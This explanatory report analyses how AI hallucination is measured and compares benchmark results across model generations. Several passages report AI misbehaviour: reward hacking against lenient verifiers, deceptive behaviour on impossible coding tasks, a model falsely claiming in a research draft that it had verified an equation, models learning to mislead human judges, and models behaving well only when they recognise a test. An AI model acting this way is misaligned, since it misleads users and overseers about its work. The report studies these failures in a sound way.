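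In the first round of results, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of all questions and Haiku on about 22%. But among the answers each model gave, excluding partially correct ones, about 56% of GPT-5's and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. Haiku gave far fewer false answers, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

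The grading rules also affect the hallucination rate. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, an answer of "25" counts as partially correct. It adds to the rate's denominator but not to the errors, so a model could lower its rate by being less precise. The grading instructions also include a response that says the model does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers. This response counts as not attempted, so a model can guess after a disclaimer without penalty.

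The net score combines right and wrong answers, but it depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for each and suggest that a later version might subtract half a point. Model A would then beat Model B by 27.5 to 23. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.65 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 39%. A model that declined every question would score 0 under any penalty, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round.

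To measure a change, a developer should also run the old and new models on the same version of the benchmark, with the same prompt and grader. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, has only 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. These changes alone lower most models' scores. The company also replaced the grading model twice in 2026, and a new grader may treat borderline answers differently.

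Even with all of this fixed, the counts do not explain why errors fell. Model B may distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, or it may decline more often.

### Plot error against coverage

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. To draw an error-coverage curve, a researcher needs an answer and a confidence for every question, including those the model would normally decline. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence, keeps the most confident ones, and calculates what share of them are wrong. Repeating this with more and more answers gives the curve.

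An ordinary test gives only one point on a model's curve of error rate against coverage, the share of questions it answers. Model A has an error rate of 47% at 95% coverage, and Model B has 32% at 44% coverage. To compare them fairly, we would measure A's error rate on only its most confident answers, keeping enough to cover 44% of the questions. The table shows two hypothetical results.

| A's answers kept | Wrong, if A's confidence is informative | Wrong, if it is nearly useless |
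|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 (5%) | 9 (45%) |
| 44 | 8 (18%) | 20 (45%) |
| 70 | 24 (34%) | 33 (47%) |
| 95 | 45 (47%) | 45 (47%) |

In the first case, A is more reliable than B at the same coverage, and B's lower hallucination rate comes from declining more questions. In the second, B is better at choosing which questions to answer.

The right-hand end of the curve, where the model must answer every question, shows whether a reduction came from more knowledge or from more caution. On PopQA, for example, Chen, Asai and colleagues' binary reward left best-guess accuracy almost unchanged, so the model had learned when to decline rather than learning more facts.

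MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only one billion parameters, is an extreme real example. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed it as having the lowest hallucination rate of all, at 1%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported its net score as −1. Neither source gave its accuracy, but the two figures imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. It declined nearly all the rest. A program that printed "I don't know" every time would have had a hallucination rate of 0% and a slightly higher net score.

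A user on the model's download page asked whether the result was a mistake, since it put the model ahead of much larger ones. OpenBMB, the Chinese group that developed the model, replied that a small model can get a low hallucination rate by often refusing to answer, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered. The group had left the result out of its description of the model for that reason.

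For a larger model in the same family, the error rate depends heavily on which of the three denominators is used. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, with a net score of −12. It was therefore wrong on about 20% of all questions, 22% of those it did not answer correctly, and 69% of those it attempted. Qwen3.5 9B had a much lower net score, −53, but got 16% of all questions right. If its confidence is informative, the answers it is most confident in could be more reliable than MiniCPM5-2B's at the same coverage. Testing this would require a curve of error rate against coverage for each model.

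A model can have a low hallucination rate without declining nearly every question. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which together imply that it got about 59% of the questions right.

The main weakness of these curves is that they depend on how the researcher measures confidence. Stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers and a separately trained selector can each rank the same answers differently. A poor curve may therefore mean that the model knows little, or that the researcher chose a poor measure of confidence. Changing the threshold in the prompt may also have little effect. When Terven and colleagues did so, the coverage of their best reinforcement learning variant barely changed.

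### Count the correct claims that remain

For short questions, this step only requires counting right answers. Replacing Model A with Model B removes 31 wrong answers and 20 right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the model is used. A pharmacist checking doses might accept losing the right answers, but someone collecting ideas to check later might not.

For long answers, the developer has to count claims as well as measure the error rate, which can fall even when an answer loses true claims. If a biography of a chemist shrinks from 20 claims, four of them false, to five claims, all true, its error rate falls from 20% to 0%, but the reader loses 11 true claims. By contrast, after binary-reward training, the average number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell by more than half, but the number of true claims hardly changed.

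Researchers can also limit such shortening through their choice of training data. For their comparison with direct preference optimization, Chen, Asai and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and chose the pair with the largest difference in factual precision among those whose lengths differed by less than 10%. Without the length limit, the model might learn that shorter answers are better. Answers of the same length can still lose detail if their claims are vaguer.

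A count of correct claims can also hide a loss of relevance, as when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model filled an answer about an immigration lawyer with facts about immigration law. One remedy is to list in advance what a good answer must contain. In Artificial Analysis' version of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB, three judges check each document against such a list, and a document fails if it omits required details or contains a material hallucination. But if the list's writers didn't think of a useful detail, a model can drop it without affecting its score.

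### Re-check with a different verifier

Errors can also move to places where the verifier does not find them. Let *e* be the true share of false claims, *d* the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and *f* the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. The measured error rate is then

*m* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose training reduces true errors from 10% to 8%, but the verifier's detection of them falls from 80% to 20%. False alarms stay at 5%. For 1,000 claims, the numbers are:

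| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 80 |
| False claims flagged | 80 | 16 |
| False claims missed | 20 | 64 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 45 | 46 |
| Measured error rate | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Measured errors fall by half, but true errors fall by only a fifth. The share of false claims among those that pass the verifier also rises, from 2.3% (20 of 875) before training to 6.8% (64 of 938) afterwards.

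Measured hallucination could fall without a real reduction if a model stopped stating birth years, which can be checked in an encyclopedia, and began inventing pets and hobbies, which usually can't be. The training scores would not reveal this change.

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs can correct the measurement by rearranging the formula:

*e* = (*m* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

With the verifier's original detection rate of 80%, correcting the measured error rate of 12.5% gives the true rate of 10%. But if the developer still uses 80% after training, correcting the measured 6.2% gives 1.6%, when the true rate is 8%. The corrected figure is less accurate than the uncorrected one because training has changed the errors. The developer therefore has to test the verifier again on answers from the trained model.

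Alternatively, the developer can use a second verifier that played no part in training. If it still detects 80% of errors and has 5% false alarms, the error rate it measures will fall from 12.5% to 11.0%. The large gap between the two verifiers' results would be the warning sign.

Recent experiments have found gaps of this kind, though they did not study hallucination itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific tasks in which a verifier checks each response against a list of criteria. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a separate reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and a stronger one agreed on 92%. With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The paper counts a criterion as wrongly credited only when the panel was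 unanimous, so its estimates of exploitation are lower limits.

The panel was still only a proxy, though a better one. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this limitation by using software policies, such as rules about who may access a system, because a program can evaluate them exactly. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on deliberately weakened verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every output without affecting training, so they could see the gap between the measured and the true reward at every step. Training on one lenient verifier produced a lower true reward than training on the exact reward in every repeated run, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. A second lenient verifier, built differently, led to more reward hacking.

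The true result can even get worse while the measured one improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of training with automatic correctness checks, derives conditions under which this happens when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. It also reports the effect in a language model, where a correction based on audits reversed the decline.

No comparable exact verifier exists for open-ended factual claims, so the closest substitute is human checking. In Tian and colleagues' study, for example, human checkers confirmed only about two-thirds of the gain that the automatic score showed on medical questions.

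A human check needs to be large enough to detect the expected change. By standard statistical formulas, a test needs about 3,200 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 10% from one of 8%. With 200 claims from each, chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. At the price Min and colleagues paid, checking 3,200 claims from biographies would cost roughly $400 per model. Errors in the same biography are often related, so a real test would need more claims and cost more.

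A second verifier can miss the same errors as the first. If two language models search the same encyclopedia, neither will find anything about a person the encyclopedia omits. The second check should therefore use different evidence as well as a different model. Errors that no available source can expose would still pass both checks.

### Test what received no reward

A model trained to avoid false dates in English biographies may still invent court cases, or give false dates in Swahili. To check for this, a developer can leave some error types, subjects and languages out of training and compare their error rates before and after training. If errors decline only in the categories used in training, the model has probably learned to avoid only those kinds of error.

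Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether improvements carry over to other kinds or sets of questions. Wu and colleagues' maths training partly carried over to factual questions, but Terven and colleagues' selector did not carry over from one set of factual questions to another. A method can also reduce one type of error much more than another. For example, web search corrected most of GPT-5.2's wrong references but few of its wrong claims about what the papers said.

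Averages can hide such differences. In AA-Omniscience's first round, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall net score and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall and seventh in science. A hospital choosing a model by its overall score could therefore miss the one that scored best in health.

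The benchmark's questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Artificial Analysis tests models in 16 languages, but its four-option multiple-choice questions measure how much a model knows in each language, not whether it would admit ignorance in Burmese as readily as in English. To test that, a developer would need to translate open questions and have speakers of each language check the translations and the grading.

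If a developer trained a model on published test questions, its score on them may improve without a real reduction in hallucination. Artificial Analysis therefore keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the public and private ones. When version 1.1 launched, the average difference across 86 models was only 0.2 points. The published questions were new at the time, so this mainly confirms that the two groups are equally difficult. If a later model did much better on the public questions, that would suggest it had been trained on them.

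GPT-5's role in writing the questions may also bias the results, because the questions' style might suit models from the same family. More generally, developers can test only the gaps that somebody thought of, and outsiders usually don't know which subjects a commercial model's training rewarded.

### Test other abilities

Training that reduces hallucination can damage abilities unrelated to factual questions. After R-Tuning, one model declined to answer most of a set of school maths problems it could previously solve. A developer should therefore repeat tests of maths, coding, instruction following and general writing. They should also read some of the answers, because a score may not show that the model has become evasive or dull.

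A single overall score is a poor substitute for these tests. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks, with AA-Omniscience accuracy counting for 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, for 5%. Replacing Model A with Model B would add 3.5 points for less hallucination and subtract 2 for lower accuracy. The index would rise by 1.5 points if nothing else changed, but a modest loss in coding could cancel that gain, and neither the large fall in hallucination nor the loss in coding would be visible in the total.

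A model's general ability and factual reliability can also differ widely. Jackson and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite.

This check should use fresh tests rather than ones already used to decide when to stop training. Chen, Asai and colleagues used some of their tests for that decision. Fresh tests would give a fairer estimate, although no set of tests covers everything people use a chatbot for.

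To attribute a reduction to a particular method, researchers also need a control, which is a copy of the same starting model trained the same way but without the factuality reward. Academic experiments often include something close to this. Companies rarely publish such a comparison, and their successive models usually differ in size, data and training, so when a new release hallucinates less, it is unclear which change caused the reduction.

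## Declines and regressions across model generations

Developers have published hallucination figures for commercial models since 2022, but they keep changing the tests. The record therefore consists of several short series, and scores can't be compared across them.

OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, by training GPT-3 on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-3 invented content 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21% of the time on tasks such as summarizing, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. These were hallucinations in the older sense, additions that the text did not support, so the figures do not measure how often either model misremembered a fact.

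### More answers and more errors in 2025

The best-known regression came three years later. On 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for its new reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The card compared them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from the card, and the third is the remainder after subtracting both from the total.

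| Test | Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, the hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3 and tripled from o1 to o4-mini. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. It observed that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct and more incorrect ones, but said that finding the cause would need more research.

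The last column supports that account if we read both published rates as shares of all the questions. OpenAI describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then the two rates would add up to 100%, and on PersonQA they do not. If the rates are shares of all questions, o1 declined about 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only about 8%. The share of questions answered therefore rose by 29 percentage points, of which 12 were correct answers and 17 were wrong. About 64% of o3's answers were correct, compared with 75% of o1's.

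Whether o3 was worse than o1 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, o1 scores 31 on PersonQA, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12. If a wrong answer loses half a point, o3 beats o1 by 42.5 to 39. On SimpleQA, o3 answered every question, which raised its correct answers by two percentage points over o1 and its wrong answers by seven. This suggests that o3 had little more information than o1 about the subjects in that test.

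Training may explain the change. OpenAI trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments a right-or-wrong reward soon eliminated abstention. But the card doesn't describe OpenAI's rewards, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI seemed to have released no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received.

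### Ordinary ChatGPT conversations

Both tests favour difficult questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with web browsing switched on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* also gives the number of correct claims per response, so readers can check whether errors fell only because the answers made fewer claims. The last column is an estimate from the other figures.

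| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 1.1 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 0.3 |

GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response than o3 and only 6% fewer correct ones, so saying less cannot explain most of the improvement. The faster GPT-5 main made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per response than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so part of its lower error rate came from giving less detail.

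The chart does not show whether GPT-5 Thinking recalled more facts, searched better or left out more of its doubtful claims. OpenAI would have to test the same models on the same prompts without browsing to distinguish better recall from better search.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported on prompts that it described as representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for factual errors in each response. Aigazine, a news site, gave these figures:

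| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

On these numbers, GPT-5.1 was a step back and GPT-5.2 more than made up for it. OpenAI's statements support the improvement in GPT-5.2 but differ on how much it matters. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) plots the results without giving the numbers in the text, and describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1, with reasoning effort set to maximum. Aigazine's figures imply 34% fewer. These descriptions can all fit the same data, because a drop from 1.5% to 0.8% of claims nearly halves the error rate but affects fewer than one claim in a hundred.

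The August and December results are not directly comparable. GPT-5 Thinking had 4.5% of its claims marked incorrect in August and 1.1% in December. If the model had simply improved, its share of responses with a major error should have fallen too, but it rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. The prompts, the grader or the way the grader counted claims must have changed. OpenAI also notes that it takes comparison values from the latest version of each older model, so the GPT-5 Thinking tested in December may have differed slightly from the one launched in August.

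OpenAI also sorted the December prompts by subject. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five subjects, including law, tax and finance, and current events.

### A regression on missing images

The same GPT-5.2 card contains one of the largest regressions in the record. OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, so a model that still answers is nearly always making something up. The table shows how often each model attempted an answer, and the results of two related tests.

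| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Deceptive behaviour on impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". The model couldn't follow that instruction and also say that it couldn't see an image, and GPT-5.2 gave priority to the format. This explains why the model did so much worse with the strict format, but not why its failure rate also rose by 20 points with the lenient one. OpenAI did not identify the change in training behind either increase.

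Meanwhile, results in ordinary use improved. In pre-release trials with real users, OpenAI monitored the models' reasoning and flagged 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. This category is broader than hallucination, covering invented facts and citations but also false reports about which tools the model had used and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.1 Thinking was the first model in which OpenAI saw a habit of calling a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

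A developer who looked only at the traffic would have missed the failure on missing images. The CharXiv result alone would have made the new model seem much worse in general, even though users encounter missing images far less often than the situations covered by the traffic.

### Conversations that users flagged

The production-like series then stopped. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, include none for hallucination. In April, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 for hallucination on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so error rates on them are much higher than in normal use.

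The table lists the results OpenAI has described for this kind of test. The Verge (2026) reported the figure for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, and the rest come from the system cards.

| Date | New model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claims 23% more likely to be correct; responses with an error 3% less frequent |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
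| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | "Slightly fewer" errors; repeats the flagged error "significantly less often" |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors; "significantly less likely" to repeat the flagged one |

OpenAI attributes the large gap between GPT-5.5's two figures to the model making more claims per response than GPT-5.4. If the older model makes ten claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of its responses contain an error. If the newer model cuts that chance to 7.7% but makes 12 or 13 claims, about 63% of its responses still contain one. In this example, each claim is more reliable, but a reader who needs a response with no errors gains almost nothing.

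OpenAI's wording leaves the size of the first improvement unclear. If claims literally became 23% more likely to be correct, then at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which is possible in a set chosen for its errors. But if OpenAI meant that wrong claims became 23% less frequent, GPT-5.4's error rate could have been anything.

OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. If GPT-5.5 Instant gave shorter answers with fewer claims overall, that could account for part of the reduction.

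For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeated the specific error a user had flagged. The model improved more on this measure than on errors overall, so it sometimes replaced the old mistake with a new one or made a different mistake elsewhere in the response. Larger models tended to make fewer errors than smaller ones, as they had on PersonQA.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the biggest improvement in this series, most noticeable when the model had little time to reason, but gives the rates only in a chart. It also describes a simple test in which the task calls for a search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did.

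The way OpenAI chose the conversations probably favours the newer model in all four comparisons. If an old model consistently gets the same tenth of prompts wrong, and OpenAI collects those prompts, the old model will fail all of them. A new model that gets an unrelated tenth of all prompts wrong is no better overall, but it will fail only about 10% of the collected ones. OpenAI notes a similar effect in the Astra card's tests of harmful requests, where it expected earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them. For hallucination, it says only that the conversations came from "prior models", so outsiders cannot estimate the size of the advantage. The measure of repeated errors is the most susceptible to this bias.

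The evidence for a steady decline since December 2025 is therefore weaker than the list of improvements suggests. OpenAI has published no later figures that continue the series on representative prompts.

### Guessing on hard questions

Over the same period, hallucination rates were around a hundred times higher on Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, which measures wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5's rate was 81% in the first round, in 2025. Published reports put later rates at 89% for GPT-5.4, 86% for GPT-5.5, 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

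These figures don't contradict OpenAI's. The two tests use different questions, AA-Omniscience allows no search, and the rates have different denominators. An invented model shows how much this can matter:

| Test | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, among answers given | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard questions, no search | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42% | 89% |
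| 1,000 ordinary questions, with search | 988 | 11 | 1 | 1.1% | 92% |

OpenAI's production-like tests measure how often a user receives a false claim, while AA-Omniscience measures what the model does when it doesn't know the answer. In both tests, the model guesses about nine times out of ten when it doesn't have the right answer. Its guesses are rare in ordinary use because it rarely lacks the answer there.

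The two kinds of test suggest that OpenAI's models became more reliable in conversation from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but no more likely to admit when they did not know an answer. Better search or more knowledge would produce this pattern. The newsletter karozieminski quotes Artificial Analysis as similarly finding that GPT-5.5 was more likely to answer questions when it did not know the answer.

The small changes within the 81% to 92% range are weak evidence of real differences between models, because the later figures are second-hand and some of the variation may come from the changes of grading model in 2026. These problems are much less likely to explain the fall from 92% to 51%.

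The rate alone does not show how much of Astra's improvement came from abstaining. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol answered 55 of every 100 questions correctly. It would then have been wrong on 92% of the other 45, or about 41. If Astra had the same accuracy, it would have been wrong on about 23, and the whole reduction would have come from replacing guesses with abstentions or partly correct answers. If Astra had instead answered 65 correctly, it would have been wrong on about 18. Extra knowledge would then account for about five of the 23 errors removed, and guessing less would still account for most of the reduction.

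OpenAI has not disclosed what changed this behaviour. It describes alignment work on Astra at every stage, from choosing pretraining data to grading responses in reinforcement learning, but does not connect this work to hallucination. A reward that penalizes wrong answers, like those Wei and colleagues tested, would have the observed effect. The training against false reports of completed work might also have this effect, if honesty about a task carries over to honesty about facts.

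### Gemini and Claude

Google's models show the largest apparent change. Gemini 3 Pro reportedly had a hallucination rate of 88% on version 1 of AA-Omniscience. On version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, the two lowest rates among the models it highlights. A news report that listed Carbon at 4.2% seems to have confused it with Argon.

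These scores come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of progress. Dropping the easiest questions should have had little effect on the rate, because removing a question that a model answers correctly doesn't change the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The corrected questions, the new questions and the new grader could all change the rate. They are unlikely to account for a gap of more than 75 points, but measuring the real change would require comparing Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon on the same version of the benchmark.

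Scores within version 1.1 can be compared directly. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score and, for some models, the accuracy or the hallucination rate. Any two of these determine the third. The table shows estimates per 100 questions. The figures for Argon are limits, because its net score is outside the top three and so cannot exceed that of Claude Fable 5.1, which is third.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
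|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most 49 | 2 to 4 | at least 49 | 4% | at most 46 |

The row for Carbon adds up to 101 because of rounding. Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but it answers at least nine fewer questions correctly than Carbon. It declines or only partly answers about half the questions or more. Its lower hallucination rate than Carbon's therefore reflects greater caution, and a user who wants an answer may prefer Carbon. Both models decline less often than MiniCPM5-1B, which declined almost every question.

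Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, at 68%, but its hallucination rate is similar to those for which OpenAI's models were criticized. Of the 32 questions in every hundred that it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to about 22. It gets nine more questions right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. Carbon scores clearly higher if each wrong answer loses one point, but the two are nearly level, at about 57 each, if the penalty is half a point.

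Claude Opus 5.5 falls between them. Its net score is 48, and its accuracy at the same setting can't be much above 66%, or it would rank higher for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is therefore at most about 57%, so it probably guesses less than Fable 5.1.

These results complicate the reputation that Anthropic's models earned on version 1, where Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score. Those scores can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's because the versions and model sizes differ. But a low hallucination rate is evidently not a fixed property of a company's models, and in October 2026 a Google model held the position that a Claude model had held a year earlier.

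Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score with the same one-point penalty for wrong answers. A series of such scores would show whether the balance of right and wrong answers was improving. Readers would also need each model's accuracy, with the same questions used in every report, to tell whether a score changed because of knowledge or abstention.

The published figures for the three companies' models do not isolate the effect of a reward for factual accuracy, or of any other single method. The academic experiments described earlier show that such rewards can reduce guessing, and the leaderboards show that guessing has fallen sharply in some commercial models, but the companies have not disclosed whether these rewards caused the drop.

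### What users still meet

A popular chatbot gives so many answers that even a low error rate produces many errors. If the rate halves while the number of answers triples, users receive 50% more false answers.

The problem is worse in long documents, because a single false claim can spoil the whole document. If each citation in a legal brief has a 1% chance of being invented, independently of the others, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented citation. The same effect explains why GPT-5.2 Thinking made errors in 0.8% of its claims but in 5.8% of its responses, according to Aigazine's figures.

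In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or suggested that someone had relied on invented material. It listed several hundred decisions by the end of 2025.

Such a count can't be turned into an error rate, because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that a lawyer removed before filing, and because the decisions often don't name the model. It will also grow as more people use chatbots for legal work and as judges learn to check, even if each new model invents fewer cases. A falling count would therefore be good evidence of improvement. The underlying weakness remains, though. On HalluHard's legal questions, about a third of the claims made by the strongest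 models with web search lacked adequate support.

Models that carry out long tasks produce a newer kind of false statement. In one incident inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's monitoring, the model's reasoning showed that it knew this was untrue. When the user challenged it, the model found that the script had filled in the expected answer without doing the calculation. By the usual definitions this is closer to lying than to hallucination, but in either case the reader of the draft would have seen a confident, unsupported statement.

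## What the partial success shows about properties without a formal definition

Developers have reduced hallucination without a rule that decides every case. Whether the same approach would work for other loosely defined properties, such as honesty or fairness, depends on why it worked here. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Labels and judges are enough to target a property.
- Training reduces only the errors that somebody scores, so progress follows the proxies.
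- Factual error is an unusually easy target, because the world often supplies an outside check.
- Developers can reduce a fault without defining it, but they cannot guarantee that it is gone.

More than one of these could be true. We can compare them by checking whether improvements extend to errors that weren't scored, whether those improvements persist under stronger optimization, and whether judges can still tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

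### Labels and judges may be enough

The most influential demonstration of this idea is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but nobody had a formula for a good backflip. Instead, a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better attempt in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices. If two clips score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

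e^(*r*₁) / (e^(*r*₁) + e^(*r*₂))

For example, the person should prefer a clip that scores 2 to a clip that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the robot to earn high scores. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

OpenAI later used the same idea, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train InstructGPT. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, thought it could also reduce hallucination. According to The Decoder, he argued that imitating examples can teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so, and that reinforcement learning could teach it when.

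The experiments on abstention largely support him. Jha and colleagues first had to show a model examples of "I don't know", and reinforcement learning then made it more selective about when to abstain. Karbasi and colleagues' theorem also supports using labels, though only for an idealised detector that eventually receives the correct label for every statement.

### Progress may follow the proxies

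Christiano and colleagues' method could also go wrong. In one experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, because the person judging it on a screen chose behavior that looked like grasping.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem using three rewards. The first is correctness, which is what developers want. The second is the approval of people who have limited time to check. The third is the automatic score used in training, which approximates that approval because asking people about every response would cost too much. Training directly raises only the automatic score. Approval and correctness may both rise with it, or only approval may.

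If models are improving on the proxy measures rather than in factual accuracy, falling hallucination rates mainly show that models have adapted to the tests. Wen and colleagues warn that developers may not notice this by reading a few responses, because responses that mislead other people can mislead them too.

### Facts may be an easy case

If a model gives the wrong year for Ilse Brandt's birth, a judge can catch the error by checking her encyclopedia entry, even if the answer seems convincing. The entry existed before the model answered, and training the model does not change it.

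Other properties have no such record. For example, a developer might ask a model whether it would follow its instructions if nobody were watching. The developer can compare the answer with the model's behaviour in tests, but a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. If a judge rewards reassuring answers, the model may learn to give more of them without becoming more likely to follow its instructions when unobserved.

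*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness (whether a statement is true) from honesty (whether the speaker believes it). Truthfulness is easier to assess because a judge does not need to know what the system believes.

Honesty can sometimes be checked, though. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it had verified an equation, but the script showed that it had not. A log can establish what a model did, but records that establish what it is aiming for are much harder to find.

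### Reduction without a guarantee

A guarantee has to cover answers that nobody has checked, and sampling can provide a limited one without a formal definition of factual error. If a developer draws 3,000 answers at random and careful checkers find no errors, the true error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this result holds only for errors that those checkers would recognise, and only while users keep asking the same mix of questions.

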